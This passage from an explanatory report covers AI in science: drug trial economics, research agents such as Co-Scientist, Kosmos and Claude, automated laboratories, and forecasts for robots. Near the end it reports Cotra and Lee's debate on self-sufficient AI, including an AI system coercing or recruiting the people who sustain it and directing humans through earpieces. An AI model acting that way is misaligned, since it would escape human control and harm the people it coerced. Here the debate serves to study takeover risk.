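So developers need to start trials of about 16 candidates for each one that succeeds. Counting the time that the failures also take, they spend 49 years of trials per success, spread over many programmes running side by side. Instant design would not change either number. A better choice of molecule could:

| Change in pass rates | Share that pass all three phases | Candidates per success | Years of trials per success |
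|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 16 | 49 |
| Phase 1 rises from 70% to 90% | 8.2% | 12 | 45 |
| Phase 1 rises to 90%, but phase 2 falls from 33% to 26% | 6.4% | 16 | 54 |
| Phase 2 doubles from 33% to 66% | 12.7% | 8 | 30 |

Doubling the phase 2 pass rate would yield about 60% more successful drugs from the same trial time. In the example, each drug would still take ten years, or eight with instant design. A better success rate therefore does much more to increase the number of new drugs than to speed up the first one.

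The promising early result in the third row could mislead. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last in later trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, which depend heavily on molecular properties that design software can improve. In phase 2, a drug can fail because blocking its target does nothing for the disease. If AI produced safer molecules aimed at the wrong proteins, they would still fail, but later, after the trials had enrolled more patients and spent more money.

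Models of protein structure such as AlphaFold can show how a molecule might fit a protein, but they provide little evidence about whether that protein causes the illness. Insilico used its software to try to answer both questions for rentosertib, so the drug's phase 3 result will be informative, although one drug can't establish a success rate.

### What to infer from a benchmark jump

A jump in a scientific benchmark is good evidence that one stage of research will soon become cheaper, if the benchmark resembles the work done in that stage. A better model can also change research immediately when scientists use its predictions directly, as they do with AlphaFold's database. A forecast of when a drug or material will be in use also has to include the time needed for the remaining stages and allow for failure.

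Isomorphic Labs reported a rise in accuracy on a benchmark in February 2026. If its first drug enters trials at the start of 2027 and trials, review and manufacturing preparation take seven years, as in the example, those steps would end in 2034. If ten candidates started together and succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 48% at ordinary pass rates and 74% if the improved model doubled the phase 2 pass rate. The benchmark result makes that doubling more plausible, but it doesn't measure pass rates in trials.

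Evidence about the pass rate will also take time to collect. If AI-designed drugs passed phase 2 at twice the usual rate of 33%, about 16 would have to finish that phase to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they passed at a rate of 50%, about 60 would have to finish. Few AI-designed drugs have reached trials, so drug discovery could be improving greatly for several years before trial results could confirm it.

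## Will AI science come from language-model agents or from specialised models?

AlphaFold and GNoME each make one kind of prediction, and scientists do the rest of the research. Language-model agents could take over much of that work. If they do, scientific progress might follow the fast, well-measured trend in language models instead of the slower growth of laboratory data. How closely it follows that trend seems to depend on how easily people can check an agent's proposals. Some of the best results so far come from agents that run specialised models as tools.

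### The two positions

The case for general agents is that much of a research project consists of reading papers, writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results, and general models already do similar work in other fields. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but that agents are different, because they work with research teams across the whole scientific process. On this view, a model that improves at long programming tasks should also improve at analysing a genome.

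The argument for specialised models is that text leaves out much of what a scientist needs to know. A language model trained on every paper about an enzyme may still be unable to predict how tightly an untested molecule will bind to it. A specialised model can make that prediction because it is trained on binding measurements.

Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, has used specialised models both to find enzymes and to design them. Biologists usually look for new CRISPR enzymes by searching for amino acid sequences similar to those of known ones. The Innovative Genomics Institute reports that AlphaFold 2's predicted structures were key to finding previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes her team's design platform, which produced an entirely new enzyme that the researchers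 showed could bind to and cut DNA.

### Google's AI co-scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticises them with the help of web searches, and a third compares them in a tournament that gives each a chess-style rating. A further agent improves the best hypotheses for the next round.

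Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept rising as it used more computation. But language models judged the tournament that produced these ratings, so they show only that the hypotheses became more convincing to a language model. Human experts ranked Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three general models for 11 goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist averaged 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if it were no better than the others. With so few goals, chance could easily explain that gap.

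Laboratory tests give stronger evidence. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 leading suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. Gottweis and colleagues also asked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, and one of the three they tested, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the concentration needed for non-leukaemic control cells. Two other types needed five to ten times more than the control cells did, so at best the drug would suit some forms of the disease. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that such results support the narrow claim that, under expert guidance, the system generated candidates that worked in laboratory cells.

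Co-Scientist also reproduced an unpublished discovery. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question and minimal background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA spreads by using the tails of different phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The test shows that an agent can reach a good hypothesis quickly, but the researchers had chosen a question they knew had an answer. They had also already done the experiments needed to tell this hypothesis apart from other plausible ones.

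### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also uses experimental results to revise its hypotheses. Ghareeb and Chang (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and suggested ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use that nobody had proposed for this disease. Laboratory results supported the choice of drug, but only a clinical trial could show whether it preserves patients' sight.

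Robin's successor, Kosmos, analyses data that people have already collected. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe runs of up to 12 hours in which agents share a record of their findings and use it to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 1,500 papers. If a scientist needs two hours for an analysis and 15 minutes for a paper, and works 174 hours a month, the equivalent human effort is:

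(166 × 2 + 1,500 × 0.25) ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months

Scientists who worked with the Kosmos team estimated that a run did the equivalent of about six months of research. They also estimated that running Kosmos for four times as many cycles only about doubled the equivalent research time.

Independent experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% accurate:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
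|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

The last figure is consistent with 11 correct statements out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Mitchener and colleagues think the weakness comes from confusing statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A typical report makes 75 to 100 claims, of which 15 to 21 would be wrong at the overall error rate. Experts have to find these errors by hand, because no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

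Kosmos has still produced useful work. In data on ageing mouse brains, it found a possible reason why some neurons are especially vulnerable, which the scientists who collected the data had missed. The same pattern appeared in another group's data. In a study of cooled mouse brains, Kosmos reproduced the researchers' main finding about how cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It could not conclusively rule out another explanation, because the dataset recorded how much of each chemical was present but not how fast the cells were making it. A more capable language model would face the same problem with the same data.

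### Agents that run specialised models

Anthropic tested the combined route by having Claude use open-source models for protein design and structure prediction to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of their designs bound, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested the designs, which still takes weeks.

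Part of the improvement may come from a large computing budget. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, more than most protein designers can afford. Anthropic has since used a general research model to rewrite more than 30 specialised biology models, which now run about four times as fast. If costs fell in proportion, the same search would cost about $2,500. Here a general model made specialised models more efficient without replacing them.

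Adaptyv Bio, one of the firms that tested the binders, expects a combination of general models that plan, specialised models that predict and design, and automated laboratories that measure. Recent comparisons of agents also show how much their tools matter. Luebbert and her team asked general agents, including Claude and GPT, and agents built for biology to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team added an ordinary program that retrieves the sequences in a fixed way.

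*A Research Agent for All Biology* reports a similar result from an earlier test. Experts rated DNA-cloning instructions from Biomni, an agent equipped with biology tools, at about 4.5 out of 5. That rating matched the one for human experts and was much higher than the one for Claude 4 Sonnet alone. Neither comparison settles the dispute, because both tested agents on retrieving or planning. A better test would have a language model and a model trained on measurements predict the same unpublished laboratory results.

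### A CRISPR-like pattern found in 21 hours

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

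One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The repeats are part of a system that Anthropic named ART, which also includes the enzyme and a neighbouring gene. Phages carry ART in their DNA. Its 3 to 21 repeats are evenly spaced in a row, similar to how CRISPR systems store their guides. Laboratory work showed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, but Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what ART does.

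Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding was new. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had studied the enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than one. The team had not published the work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre told CNN "it is essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that Anthropic's search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the company implied.

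Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on ART, that Claude had not trained on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Its technical report describes the human role in more detail. The search ran without intervention, but in the later analysis, people decided what to do and Claude wrote and ran the code.

The public evidence is not enough to establish who deserves credit. If Anthropic's account is right, agents took less than a day to find a pattern that specialists had also noticed, much as Co-Scientist did with its phage hypothesis. If Copenhagen's unpublished work reached the model, the search is weaker evidence that agents can spot something new. Either way, the search narrowed a huge database to 19 leads faster than any human team could.

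Biologists disagree with Anthropic about how much of a discovery that is. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports Lucas Harrington's argument that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. For ART, that requires experiments on the enzyme and on infected bacteria. More agents could suggest more experiments, but labs would still have to run them to get the results.

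### Mathematics moves faster

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore made no reported progress on about nine in ten.

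In laboratory biology, testing 4,000 ideas to find 372 good ones would be a huge project. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so failed attempts take little effort to reject. This advantage is greatest where software can do the checking. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with formal code of this kind, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The other 400 or so need human readers, and checking them all would take one mathematician about eight years at a week per paper.

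A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem matters. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* notes that an earlier OpenAI result on a million-dollar problem drew the same two complaints as ART. Critics said that the result might not be the one experts cared about most and that it used somebody's work without credit, but neither complaint made the mathematics wrong.

### Why cheap checking may matter more than data

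A simple formula shows why checking has such a large effect. If each idea costs g to produce and c to check, and a share q of ideas turn out to be right, then:

cost per confirmed result = (g + c) / q

Suppose an idea costs $1,000 from a scientist and $1 from an agent, and one in ten is right in both cases:

| Cost of checking an idea | Cost per result with a scientist's ideas | Cost per result with an agent's ideas | Improvement |
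|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10,010 | $20 | 500-fold |
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $10,010 | 2-fold |
| $1 million | $10.01 million | $10 million | 0.1% |

Cheap checking also makes up for poor judgement. If only one in a hundred of the agent's ideas were right, each result would cost $200 with the $1 check, a fiftieth of what it would cost with the scientist. With the $1,000 check, each result would cost about $100,000, five times what it would cost with the scientist. Where checks are expensive, agents have to help by choosing better ideas to test, as Claude apparently did with protein binders.

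Developers can also use a quick automated check for reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. A computer can check huge numbers of proofs and programs, but a laboratory that takes weeks to test a protein can't test nearly as many candidates. In mathematics, the same check therefore filters a model's answers and helps improve its later ones.

The amount of data is a less consistent guide. The Go program needed no human games because it could score its own, while a billion extra protein sequences did not reliably improve predictions of what mutations do. AlphaFold's developers could score a prediction in seconds against a structure that a laboratory had already measured, even though measuring a new structure is slow. Past measurements can therefore provide a quick check, at least for questions similar to ones scientists have already answered.

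These are only a few cases, and a quick check can also favour the wrong results, as with GNoME's doubtful crystals. Kosmos can calculate statistical significance instantly, but a statistically significant result may not matter. Forecasters therefore have to ask how well a quick check identifies the results scientists want.

### Where the language trend is a fair guide

Most sciences contain both kinds of work, so it makes more sense to apply the trend to tasks than to whole disciplines. The waiting times here are rough:

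| Task | How scientists check the answer | Wait | Is the language trend a fair guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in formal language | Proof checker | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Speeding up scientific software | Run it and compare the output | Hours | Yes |
| Reanalysing existing data | Rerun the code; experts judge the interpretation | Days to weeks | Mostly, until the data run out |
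| Suggesting hypotheses from the literature | Experiments | Weeks to years | For the number of ideas, but not for how many are right |
| Designing a protein binder | Make it and measure binding | Weeks | Partly, through better use of specialised models |
| Finding out what an unknown enzyme does | Experiments on cells and purified proteins | Months or longer | Only for planning and analysis |
| Showing that a drug helps patients | Clinical trials | Years | No |

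The trend is most useful for mathematics, theoretical computer science and the parts of biology and physics that can be done with code or existing data. In materials science, it applies more to simulation than to making and testing samples. It is least useful for medicine and the parts of biology where nobody has yet measured the relevant quantity. Agents may still speed up that work by choosing better experiments, but its pace depends on how many experiments laboratories can run and how long each takes.

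## Can self-driving laboratories supply the missing scientific data?

Self-driving laboratories could supply much of the missing data where experiments are short, cheap and easy to measure. In the best published examples, one lab tried hundreds of powder recipes in 17 days and another tried tens of thousands of protein-making mixtures in six months. Both still needed people to maintain the equipment and check the results, and neither showed that robots can speed up experiments that are slow by nature.

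### One turn of the loop

Suppose a laboratory wants the recipe that yields the most of some compound. A model trained on earlier experiments predicts each recipe's yield and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule then chooses what to try next. One common rule is:

score = μ + κσ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much weight the laboratory gives to information compared with immediate success. Suppose recipe A has a predicted yield of 60%, give or take 5 points, and recipe B 50%, give or take 20. If κ is 0, the laboratory tries A. If κ is 1, B scores 70 and A scores 65, so the laboratory tries B. B will probably yield less than A, but its yield could be much higher than predicted.

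Robots then mix and heat the ingredients, and an instrument measures the product. If B yields only 30%, with a measurement error of 10 points, the model weights the old prediction and the new measurement by one over the square of their uncertainties:

new μ = (50/20² + 30/10²) ÷ (1/20² + 1/10²) = 34

new σ = 1 ÷ √(1/20² + 1/10²) ≈ 9

The experiment failed, but it more than halved the uncertainty about B. The model also lowers its predictions for similar recipes before the next round begins.

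Chemists would rarely publish a result like that. Liam Fedus, co-founder of the start-up Periodic Labs, says in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* that autonomous laboratories produce "valuable negative results which are seldom published". A model trained only on published recipes learns which temperatures worked but not the temperatures at which a recipe stops working. Published measurements can also be too noisy to learn from. The venture firm a16z, a Periodic investor, gives the example of formation enthalpies, the heat that a compound absorbs or releases as it forms.

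### A-Lab and its correction

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days in which Berkeley's A-Lab tried to make inorganic powders of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. One model proposed up to five recipes for each target by analogy with published ones, and another set the heating temperature. Robot arms moved each sample from a mixing station to one of four furnaces and then to an X-ray diffraction instrument, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. If less than half of the product was the target, a planning algorithm selected another recipe.

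That algorithm used failed experiments to choose better recipes. It identified 88 reactions between pairs of substances that occurred on the way to the products. It could then skip any new recipe that would lead to intermediates already recorded, which cut the number of recipes to search by up to 80%. For one calcium iron phosphate, the early recipes formed intermediates that would release very little energy by turning into the target, so the reaction stalled. The algorithm found a route whose last step released almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70%.

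But most of the successes didn't need the loop. Of the 36 compounds that A-Lab made, 30 came from initial recipes based on the literature, and the planning algorithm accounted for the other six.

About 70% of the 353 recipes failed, leaving roughly 250 negative results that are easy to misread. Eleven of the missed targets involved reactions that were too slow for A-Lab's four-hour heating. When Szymanski's team reground the samples by hand and heated them further, two more targets formed. A model trained to predict which recipes fail would therefore learn the effects of A-Lab's heating schedule as much as the underlying chemistry.

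The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, and reviews have repeated those numbers. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the diffraction data identified them. In an *Author Correction* about two years later, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one of the 41 compounds, which they had mistakenly included in the training data. They analysed the diffraction patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive because other known compounds could have produced similar patterns.

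The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. This counts a target as made even if some of its atoms are disordered, the issue behind Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection to GNoME's crystals. The result is good evidence that robots can make many of the compounds selected by calculation, but poor evidence that they discover unknown ones. It also raises a concern about training data, because a tenth of the successes the software reported were doubtful, and faster robots would produce more doubtful labels in the same time.

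A-Lab has since improved. Its first version worked in open air, which ruled out many battery materials. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes an airtight successor, in which a language-model agent plans experiments on lithium compounds. In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) reports that A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

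### GPT-5 and 36,000 mixtures

The largest published experiment of this kind comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory that customers control through software. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up cells instead of in living ones. The extract needs DNA, salts, sugars and many other ingredients, whose interactions are hard to predict.

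In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each mixture. Software rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots dispensed the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch.

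After six rounds over six months, the best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 designed 480 plates in these rounds, and only two had fundamental errors. It had also suggested several of the previous record mixture's ingredients before it had seen the paper describing them.

How much of the saving came from GPT-5 is less clear. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract, and GPT-5 got internet access, more detailed data and the record-holders' paper. Costs then fell sharply, but the experiment can't separate these causes. A second run with the same robots and a conventional optimisation program would have helped isolate GPT-5's contribution. Smith's team tested one part of the selection process by having another language model rank GPT-5's designs, but the ranking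 did not clearly pick out better ones.

The $422 mixture set the record in small tubes that people filled by hand, where it produced 3.04 grams per litre. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid, it produced only 0.29, the lowest plate result of the six finalists. A laboratory can therefore collect a huge amount of data in its own containers and still need manual tests to find out what works in others.

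OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one type of extract. When Smith and colleagues used one of the finalists to make twelve other proteins, a standard gel test clearly showed six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and government programmes

Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025. Its other founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, worked on both GNoME and A-Lab. The company's first aim was to find new superconductors. It had a working laboratory at launch, but Cubuk said the robots would "take a bit to train", according to *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*.

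Periodic, whose launch *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy* describes, has since released its first model. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Periodic Neon came out in September 2026, has about a trillion parameters and had extra training on data from Periodic's own laboratory. It interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, the step that caused A-Lab's trouble, and beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. This suggests that laboratory data can teach a model something that text does not, though interpreting a pattern is a much smaller achievement than finding a superconductor.

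Lila Sciences combines AI with robotic laboratories. The newest announcement about the company, reported by Newsroom America, is that Amazon committed up to $100 million on 1 December 2026 to a programme in which Amazon's researchers will use Lila's laboratories to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials.

The US government's Genesis Mission is larger. The Department of Energy says the mission has grown to nearly 300 research projects in a year, according to AIAIAI.FYI. In October 2026, the department chose the national laboratory SLAC to lead a project on autonomous discovery in catalysis, and SLAC (2026) lists eight other Genesis projects in which it will play a key role. AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026) describes another SLAC-led project, to build a platform that turns existing research facilities into self-driving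 laboratories. Because these are plans, forecasters can learn from them where money is going but not how much data it will produce.

### How long would it take to match a large dataset?

A-Lab made 36 compounds in 17 days, or 2.1 a day, and tried about 21 recipes a day. The Materials Project, a database that many materials models learn from, contains more than 150,000 materials, according to MIT News. At A-Lab's published pace, making that many would take:

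150,000 ÷ 2.1 per day ≈ 71,000 days ≈ 194 years

A hundred such laboratories would take just under two years. The table shows the same calculation for other datasets. Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, or roughly 200 a day.

| Dataset to match | Entries | What the laboratory counts | One laboratory | A hundred laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gaps in Matbench | 4,604 | Compounds made by A-Lab | 6 years | 3 weeks |
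| Materials Project | 150,000 | Compounds made by A-Lab | 194 years | 2 years |
| Materials Project | 150,000 | Recipes tried by A-Lab | 20 years | 10 weeks |
| Solved protein structures in 2021 | 100,000 | Mixtures tested by Ginkgo | 17 months | 5 days |

The comparison in the last row is absurd, because a protein-making mixture doesn't reveal a protein's shape, and it shows that a count means little by itself. The other rows also compare unlike things. The Materials Project consists largely of properties that a computer can calculate without anyone making a sample, and A-Lab would need another instrument to measure band gaps.

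Experiments vary widely in the money and time they require. The ingredients of Smith and colleagues' best mixture cost less than three cents per well at the prices they used, while each A-Lab sample spends at least four hours in a furnace.

Noise also affects how many measurements a laboratory needs. In Ginkgo's first round, copies of the same mixture often differed by more than 40%, until staff changed the ingredients' concentrations and brought the typical figure down to 17%. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, a laboratory with 40% noise would need about 22 copies of each mixture to match the precision of four copies at 17%. Most of the project's "almost 150,000 datapoints" are four copies each of 36,000 mixtures.

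Variety matters most if the data are meant to train a general model. When n experiments share a common factor, such as the same protein, their results are correlated. For estimating an average across all proteins, they are worth only:

n_effective = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between results for the same protein. If r is only 0.1, then 36,000 experiments on one protein provide about as much information about proteins in general as ten experiments on ten different proteins. They are still very useful for improving production of that one protein. A-Lab's targets covered 33 elements, so a model may learn more about chemistry in general from its 353 recipes than one would expect from so few.

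### Where the loop slows down

Adding laboratories lets scientists run more experiments at once, but it doesn't make any single experiment finish sooner. If each test takes a month, a scientist can complete at most 12 successive rounds of testing a year, however many laboratories there are. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in biomedicine, each of these slow tests is also only partly informative.

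Even when experiments are fast, the loop pauses between rounds. A 20-hour reaction would allow about 220 rounds in six months, but OpenAI and Ginkgo completed six. They ran 32 to 146 plates in each round, and people took time between rounds to improve the process and buy new ingredients. Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the robots' protocols and loaded the supplies.

Sample preparation and instrument time both limit A-Lab's output. Longer heating might have produced purer compounds, but heating each batch for 24 hours instead of four would have left less furnace time for other batches. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots stop, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

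New tasks are even harder. AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a robot. R&D World reports that the physical robot fully carried out two of five test experiments.

### The same robots, the same problem

Many of these limits stem from robotic manipulation. According to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), the robots in most self-driving laboratories move samples without detecting or correcting errors as they happen. This works only while every vial is in its programmed position.

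In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues try to make laboratories more adaptable by using agents that build simulated copies of the equipment, practise new robot skills there and refine them on the real machines. For fine insertion, the robot needed force feedback because its cameras and calibration were not accurate enough. In one demonstration, it made light-emitting nanocrystals in 96 wells, a process with 19 robotic stages and eight hours at 60°C. If each stage worked 99% of the time, about one run in six would need help. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans.

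Laboratories are easier to automate than homes. They can buy standard plates, fix instruments in place and choose experiments that suit the robots, so they don't have to wait for a general-purpose robot. But the further the work goes beyond standard plates, the more it requires the skills that household and factory robots lack. A forecast that robots will remain clumsy for decades but will soon automate most laboratory work is therefore hard to defend.

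### Which data could come soon

Measurements of how mutations affect proteins are a promising target. Many of these tests are short, and Spinner and colleagues found that even a modest number of them improved predictions. Recipes for inorganic powders are also promising, because A-Lab has already shown that robots can record the failures that journals leave out. For some measured properties of materials, public datasets are so small that a few dozen laboratories with the right instruments could make them several times larger within a few years.

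Robots will help much less with the data that medicine needs most, because clinical trials will still take years. They also can't quickly measure a decade of battery wear, although accelerated tests can estimate it.

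## What dates do forecasters give, and what do they rest on?

Forecasters' dates for capable robots run from the end of 2026 to the 2070s. Much of that range comes from forecasters predicting different events, such as a robot that unloads trucks, a robot butler or an economy without human workers. The rest comes from disagreement about robot hands, data and the extent to which smarter AI can speed up physical work.

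### Dates for robots

Many of the earliest dates come from people who sell robots. Elon Musk expects Tesla to build a useful version of its Optimus humanoid at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027, but he gave no number of robots, so it is unclear what would count as a miss (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). Musk also has a personal stake, because his Tesla pay deal reportedly pays out in full only after the company sells a million humanoids (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025, *Are humanoid robots creepy?*). The head of Neura Robotics makes a broader prediction, that robots will take over all physical work within two to five years (Tom's Guide, *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*).

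*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) cites another humanoid company's chief executive, who promised robots in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. The top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the end of 2030 is 10 million humanoids a year. Even at that rate, supplying those homes would take the whole world's output for more than a year.

Some early dates come from outside the robot companies. Jacob Rintamaki, a writer on robotics, argued in early 2026 that robots could soon handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that two-legged robots would be helping tradespeople within two years, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. Fortune (2026) expects robots to unload trucks in 2027 and household humanoids to arrive in the 2040s. The Economist's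 *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that robots may instead reach homes first.

Goldberg and Rodney Brooks are the best-known sceptics. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News, in an interview The Robot Report published in September 2025, that no robot could yet change a light bulb and that the skilled trades were "very safe". Brooks, who started building humanoids at MIT in 1992, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Both also stand to gain if customers don't wait for humanoids, because Goldberg's company makes parcel-sorting machines and Brooks's makes mobile warehouse robots.

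The most demanding target is self-sufficient AI, which Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra defines it as AI systems that could keep growing their population if every human died, using their robots, mines, factories and power plants.

| Forecaster | When | Target | Forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rintamaki | Early 2026 | Human-speed handling of objects, 90% reliable in general use | Possible by the end of 2026 | Many kinds of data and computing that can grow at once |
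| Musk | December 2026 | A useful Optimus, built at scale | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Tesla's own plans |
| Clark | May 2026 | Two-legged robots help tradespeople | By May 2028 | Recent pace of AI progress |
| Head of Neura Robotics | Undated | Robots do every physical task | 2 to 5 years | Judgement |
| Rene Haas, head of the chip designer Arm | December 2025 | Automation of "large sections" of factory work | 5 to 10 years | Humanoids that can switch tasks |
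| Adam Jonas, Morgan Stanley analyst | Undated | A general-purpose humanoid for household chores | About a decade | Advances still needed in hardware and AI |
| Goldberg | September 2025 | Humanoid surgeons and butlers | Not within 10 years | The data gap and poor dexterity |
| Brooks | January 2018 | A robot that can get around almost any US home | Affordable no earlier than 2035 | Past technologies and experience of selling robots |
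| Brooks | March 2025 | Working robots with dexterity near that of human hands | Not by 2036 | Missing touch data |
| Cotra | Undated | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years | Smarter AI and automation of the whole supply chain |
| Lee | Undated | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years | Delivery robots and self-driving cars |

### Why Cotra and Lee are 40 years apart

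Cotra thinks that robots mainly lack good enough AI. If so, a better model could make existing humanoids useful at once, and the main limit would then be how fast factories can build more. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from ready. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, even if its AI is excellent. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a first fully capable prototype to at least 100 million cheap, repairable robots.

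Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether machines will do the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects companies to buy simple machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to pay a person for the rest. That would make business sense, but it would leave AI dependent on people in mines, forests and crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle the remaining tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once.

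Undocumented knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't in textbooks. Cotra replies that either companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, or AI will work it out by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

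Recent experiments give both Cotra and Lee some support. GPT-6 Astra made cheap existing robot arms far more useful, as Cotra would expect, but its failures with a puzzle piece are the kind of contact problem that worries Lee. An earlier milestone may matter more for policy. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and argues that it would be dangerous if that number fell to a few thousand, because an AI system could coerce or recruit that many. Lee doubts that so few people would be enough before full automation. But he thinks AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them.

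### Dates for scientific discovery

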